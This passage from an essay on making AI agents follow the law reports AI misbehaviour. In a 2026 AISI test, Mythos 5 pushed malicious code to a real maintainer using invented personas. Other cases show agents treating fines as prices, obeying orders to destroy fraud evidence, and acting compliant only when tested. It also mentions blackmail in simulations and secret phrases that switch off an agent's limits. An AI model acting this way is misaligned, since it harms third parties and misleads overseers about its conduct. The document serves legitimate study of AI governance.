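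Hernandez Delgado describes a reward scheme drafted by Gabriel Weil. A person who wants an agent's services would sign a contract with trusted human intermediaries, promising a benefit if the agent performed well. The intermediaries would then promise to pass the benefit on in whatever form the agent requested. The agent could not enforce that promise, so it would have to trust them. The scheme would also work only on an agent that wants something people can give it.

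The main objection to law-following AI is that developers may not know how to build it. Several recent experiments bear on this.

### Mythos 5 and the software maintainer

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well agents could break into simulated computer networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran one challenge 122 times across seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer to accept it. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

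AISI's choices made this more likely. It gave the agents internet access, disabled the developers' safeguards against hacking and did not tell the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also suggested that the task had no permitted solution. But agents sometimes behaved this way even when they had the instructions they needed.

If a human had done what Mythos 5 did, a court would want to know whether that person realised the maintainer was real. The model had called its targets "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether this explained the attack by replaying the run in a simulation. They stopped the replay just before the attack, added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's own summary of its work, and let it continue. Each piece suggested or stated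 that the maintainer was a real person or that the model was on the real internet. Separately, they asked the model about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

With about four pieces of evidence added, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the test. But when it returned to the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 pieces added. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 samples. The explicit prohibition therefore worked much better than evidence from which the model should have concluded that it shouldn't attack. This is a problem for exploratory systems, because nobody can list in advance all the wrongs they might commit.

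Järviniemi and colleagues think the model engaged in "motivated reasoning". For example, it often treated a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although human programmers use such assistants too. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If courts accepted an agent's stated beliefs as an excuse, they would often have to excuse an agent that reasons like this.

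The researchers then built 100 simulated scenarios to see whether other models would attack outsiders who had nothing to do with the task.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
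| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The zeros for GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 should be interpreted differently. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it expected the attack to fail, so it might behave worse if attacking were easier. Opus 5.5 gave better reasons, but it may have recognised the test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in a test of its alignment (whether it acts as its developer intends) in only 2% of runs, while the newer Anthropic models raised it much more often. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs it stated that the results it received were fabricated.

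Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms the count of nine runs. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". In September, Anthropic had found biased reasoning and recklessness in separate incidents involving its models, and was most worried by the one involving Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about why Anthropic's newer models did better. The possible explanations are better training and awareness of being tested, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't separate the two. A regulator deciding whether to certify one of these models would face the same difficulty.

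### When obeying the law costs money

AISI measured whether agents stayed within the scope of a task. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested whether agents obeyed a legal rule. They told twelve models to buy toner cartridges for a simulated company and keep costs down. An environmental regulation required a certified supplier for purchases over $1,000. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800. The models' compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% across versions of the test.

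When the instructions stated only that the regulation required certified suppliers, ten of the twelve models complied every time. When the researchers added that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400, compliance fell for seven models and stayed at 100% for the other five. Gemini 3 Flash dropped from 100% to 34%, and Gemma 4 from 100% to 48%. These models seem to have treated the fine as a price. Similarly, in a well-known study of daycare centres, parents collected their children late more often after the centres began fining them for it.

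This complicates proposals to punish AI systems, since a penalty may weaken a rule the agent would otherwise have followed. But the added text also revealed that enforcement was weak, so learning about either the penalty or the weak enforcement could have caused the drop. Pressure from people inside the company could also lead the agent to abandon the rule, as when a manager asked it to save money.

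In 96% of more than 6,000 violations, the rule appeared in the model's stated reasoning before the model broke it. Monitoring that reasoning could therefore have caught most of the violations. The experiment covered one kind of purchase, and most of the models were ones companies can download and run themselves, rather than the strongest available by late 2026.

Other tests also found large differences between models. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) describes a scenario in which a chief executive orders an agent to destroy evidence of fraud and violence. Over ten runs each, Amazon's Nova 2 and Z.ai's GLM 4.7 always obeyed, Grok-4 obeyed half the time, and two Claude Sonnet models always refused. This one scenario doesn't show how the models would respond to less obvious crimes.

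*EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) tests whether agents break the law without anyone asking them to. It consists of ordinary requests in 600 categories across six areas of EU law, and the results showed that current training methods don't make agents as legally reliable as they need to be. Each test involves a single step, so the benchmark can't detect an offence made up of several harmless-looking actions.

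These failures likely occur partly because developers reward agents for finishing tasks. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) calls it a "Success Paradox" when a benchmark gives an agent full marks for a result whether or not the agent followed the rules. Developers could instead give no credit for results that agents reached illegally, but they would need a reliable way to detect those cases.

### Whether obedience lasts

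Hernandez Delgado accepts that the law could impose duties on agents but doubts that developers can make compliance last. An agent may learn to look obedient during tests and behave differently afterwards, which Hernandez Delgado calls "performative compliance". In one study of 25 models, five were more likely to produce harmful output when they seemed to treat the situation as real use. In another, Anthropic placed 16 models in simulated companies and found that explicit prohibitions only partly reduced blackmail and leaks. AISI's later results strengthen this objection.

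There is some evidence on the other side. Researchers in Luxembourg gave eight models 322 requests for help violating the laws of war, and most of the models refused more than 90% of them, though these were single requests for something obviously illegal. Mythos 5 also gave the right answer when AISI asked it a direct question.

O'Keefe and colleagues don't claim that agents will obey the law by default. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan want researchers to study whether agents behave the same way when nobody is watching, and whether a secret phrase could switch off an agent's limits. They respond to the doubt about training by putting the burden of proof on whoever wants to deploy the agent. If nobody can provide that proof yet, the requirement would effectively keep AI agents out of prosecutions and policing. That seems reasonable for coercive government work, but keeping agents out of ordinary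 business would be a serious drawback.

Hernandez Delgado would also monitor agents after release, retest them whenever their tools or abilities change, and keep the power to restrict them. This treats an agent like a professional who generally obeys the law but occasionally breaks a rule. Hard limits complement this approach because they work even when training fails.

### Trivial, vague and conflicting laws

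Even a perfectly obedient agent would cause problems, because people don't expect everyone to always follow every law. The workshop report notes that drivers resent perfect enforcement even of traffic laws they support. Automatic compliance could also mean fully applying privacy rules that regulators rarely enforce and that legislators never meant to apply so strictly. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan reply that agents need not follow every law. They propose starting with laws that protect people's basic interests and the legal order, and they accept that perfect obedience to many laws is probably undesirable. Someone would still have to choose the laws and decide how strictly an agent must follow each one.

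They respond to the objection that law is vague by arguing that it is usually clearer than the alternative, training agents on moral principles that the developer picks. Law also comes from elected legislatures, and courts can settle disputes about its meaning. This is a good argument for preferring law to a company's own values, but it helps less when the agent acts, because the agent has to decide before any court has ruled.

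Conflicting laws are harder to handle, because a company may have to hand over data under one country's law and keep it secret under another's. Agents that work for the American government mostly avoid this problem, but the president has authority to interpret the law for the executive branch, and could declare an order legal when most lawyers thought otherwise. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan think Congress could still require law-following agents, but they list the question as unresolved.

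Hernandez Delgado's most difficult objection concerns agents that obey the words of a rule but defeat its purpose. Agents trained to follow the words will look for loopholes, while agents trained to follow the purpose will have to judge what a law is for, which brings back the moral disagreements that law was supposed to avoid. The workshop participants did not settle which approach an agent should take. A partial answer is that judges also look for a law's purpose, using its text, its history and earlier cases. An agent restricted to those materials would have less freedom than one that asked what was good, although judges who use them still disagree.

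### A profitable act that no court has considered

Suppose a city lets delivery companies reserve loading bays for free and cancel at any time. One company asks an exploratory agent to find new sources of profit. The agent works out that it could earn $2,000 a day by reserving most of the bays every morning and charging other companies to cancel a booking when they need the space. No rule mentions selling cancellations and no court has considered it, so whether the agent goes ahead depends on its instructions.

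| Instruction | What the agent does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Obey clear rules only | Sells the cancellations | Ignores what the free bays are for |
| Predict what a court would hold | Depends on how confident it must be | Few similar cases to learn from |
| Act as a reasonable person would | Probably drops the idea | May reject harmless new ideas too |
| Stop and ask | Waits for an answer | Slow, and the person it asks may want the profit |

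An agent that obeys only clear rules is easy to test, but it will exploit every gap in them. *Superintelligence and Law* quotes a prediction that an AI system told to seek "maximum profit legally" would find new hacks, some so far beyond human understanding that people would never notice them. In doing so, the system would be following its instruction correctly.

Predicting a court's decision can catch some of these schemes, but only if the agent's instruction is precise. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 60% chance that a court would allow the sales, which would earn $200,000 over 100 days. If a court ruled against the company, the company would lose that money and pay an equal penalty. The expected profit is 0.6 × $200,000 − 0.4 × $200,000 = $40,000, so an agent that treats the law as a cost would go ahead. If only one such scheme in ten reached a court, the chance of a penalty would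 fall to 4% and the expected profit would rise to $184,000.

A law-following agent should ignore its chance of getting caught when deciding whether to act. It should predict how a court would rule if the case were certain to reach one, and act only if its confidence that the court would find the action lawful is above a set threshold. With a threshold of 90%, it would not sell the cancellations. Its prediction may be poor, though, because courts often leave part of their reasoning out of their judgments, and none of those judgments concerns loading bays.

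A reasonable person would probably see that the city provides the bays for drivers who need to unload, and would not charge them for getting out of the way. Language models can imitate such judgements fairly well. The workshop report describes a study in which models, like human jurors, judged a failure to take a precaution more by how common the precaution was than by its cost and benefits. But there is no common practice for a new idea, and an agent that distrusted everything unusual would reject not only this scheme but also many good ones, such as sharing unused bays with competitors at no charge.

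Asking is safest when the agent asks a lawyer who doesn't benefit from the answer, or the city. The manager who wanted new profits has a reason to approve, and Okamoto and colleagues found that such pressure can make agents abandon a rule they know about. One of OpenAI's agents even accepted permission from another agent. But at $500 a question, legal review for an agent with 20 new ideas a day would cost the company $10,000 a day.

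The best instruction would probably tell the agent to always obey clear rules, act alone when it is confident that a court would approve, and ask about everything else. The reasonable-person test would be a useful extra check for schemes that are technically legal but defeat a rule's purpose. The agent would also have to describe its idea honestly. If it reasoned as Mythos 5 did, it might call the scheme a parking service and leave out the drivers who would lose their free bays. An accurate description would let the city close the loophole before the first sale.
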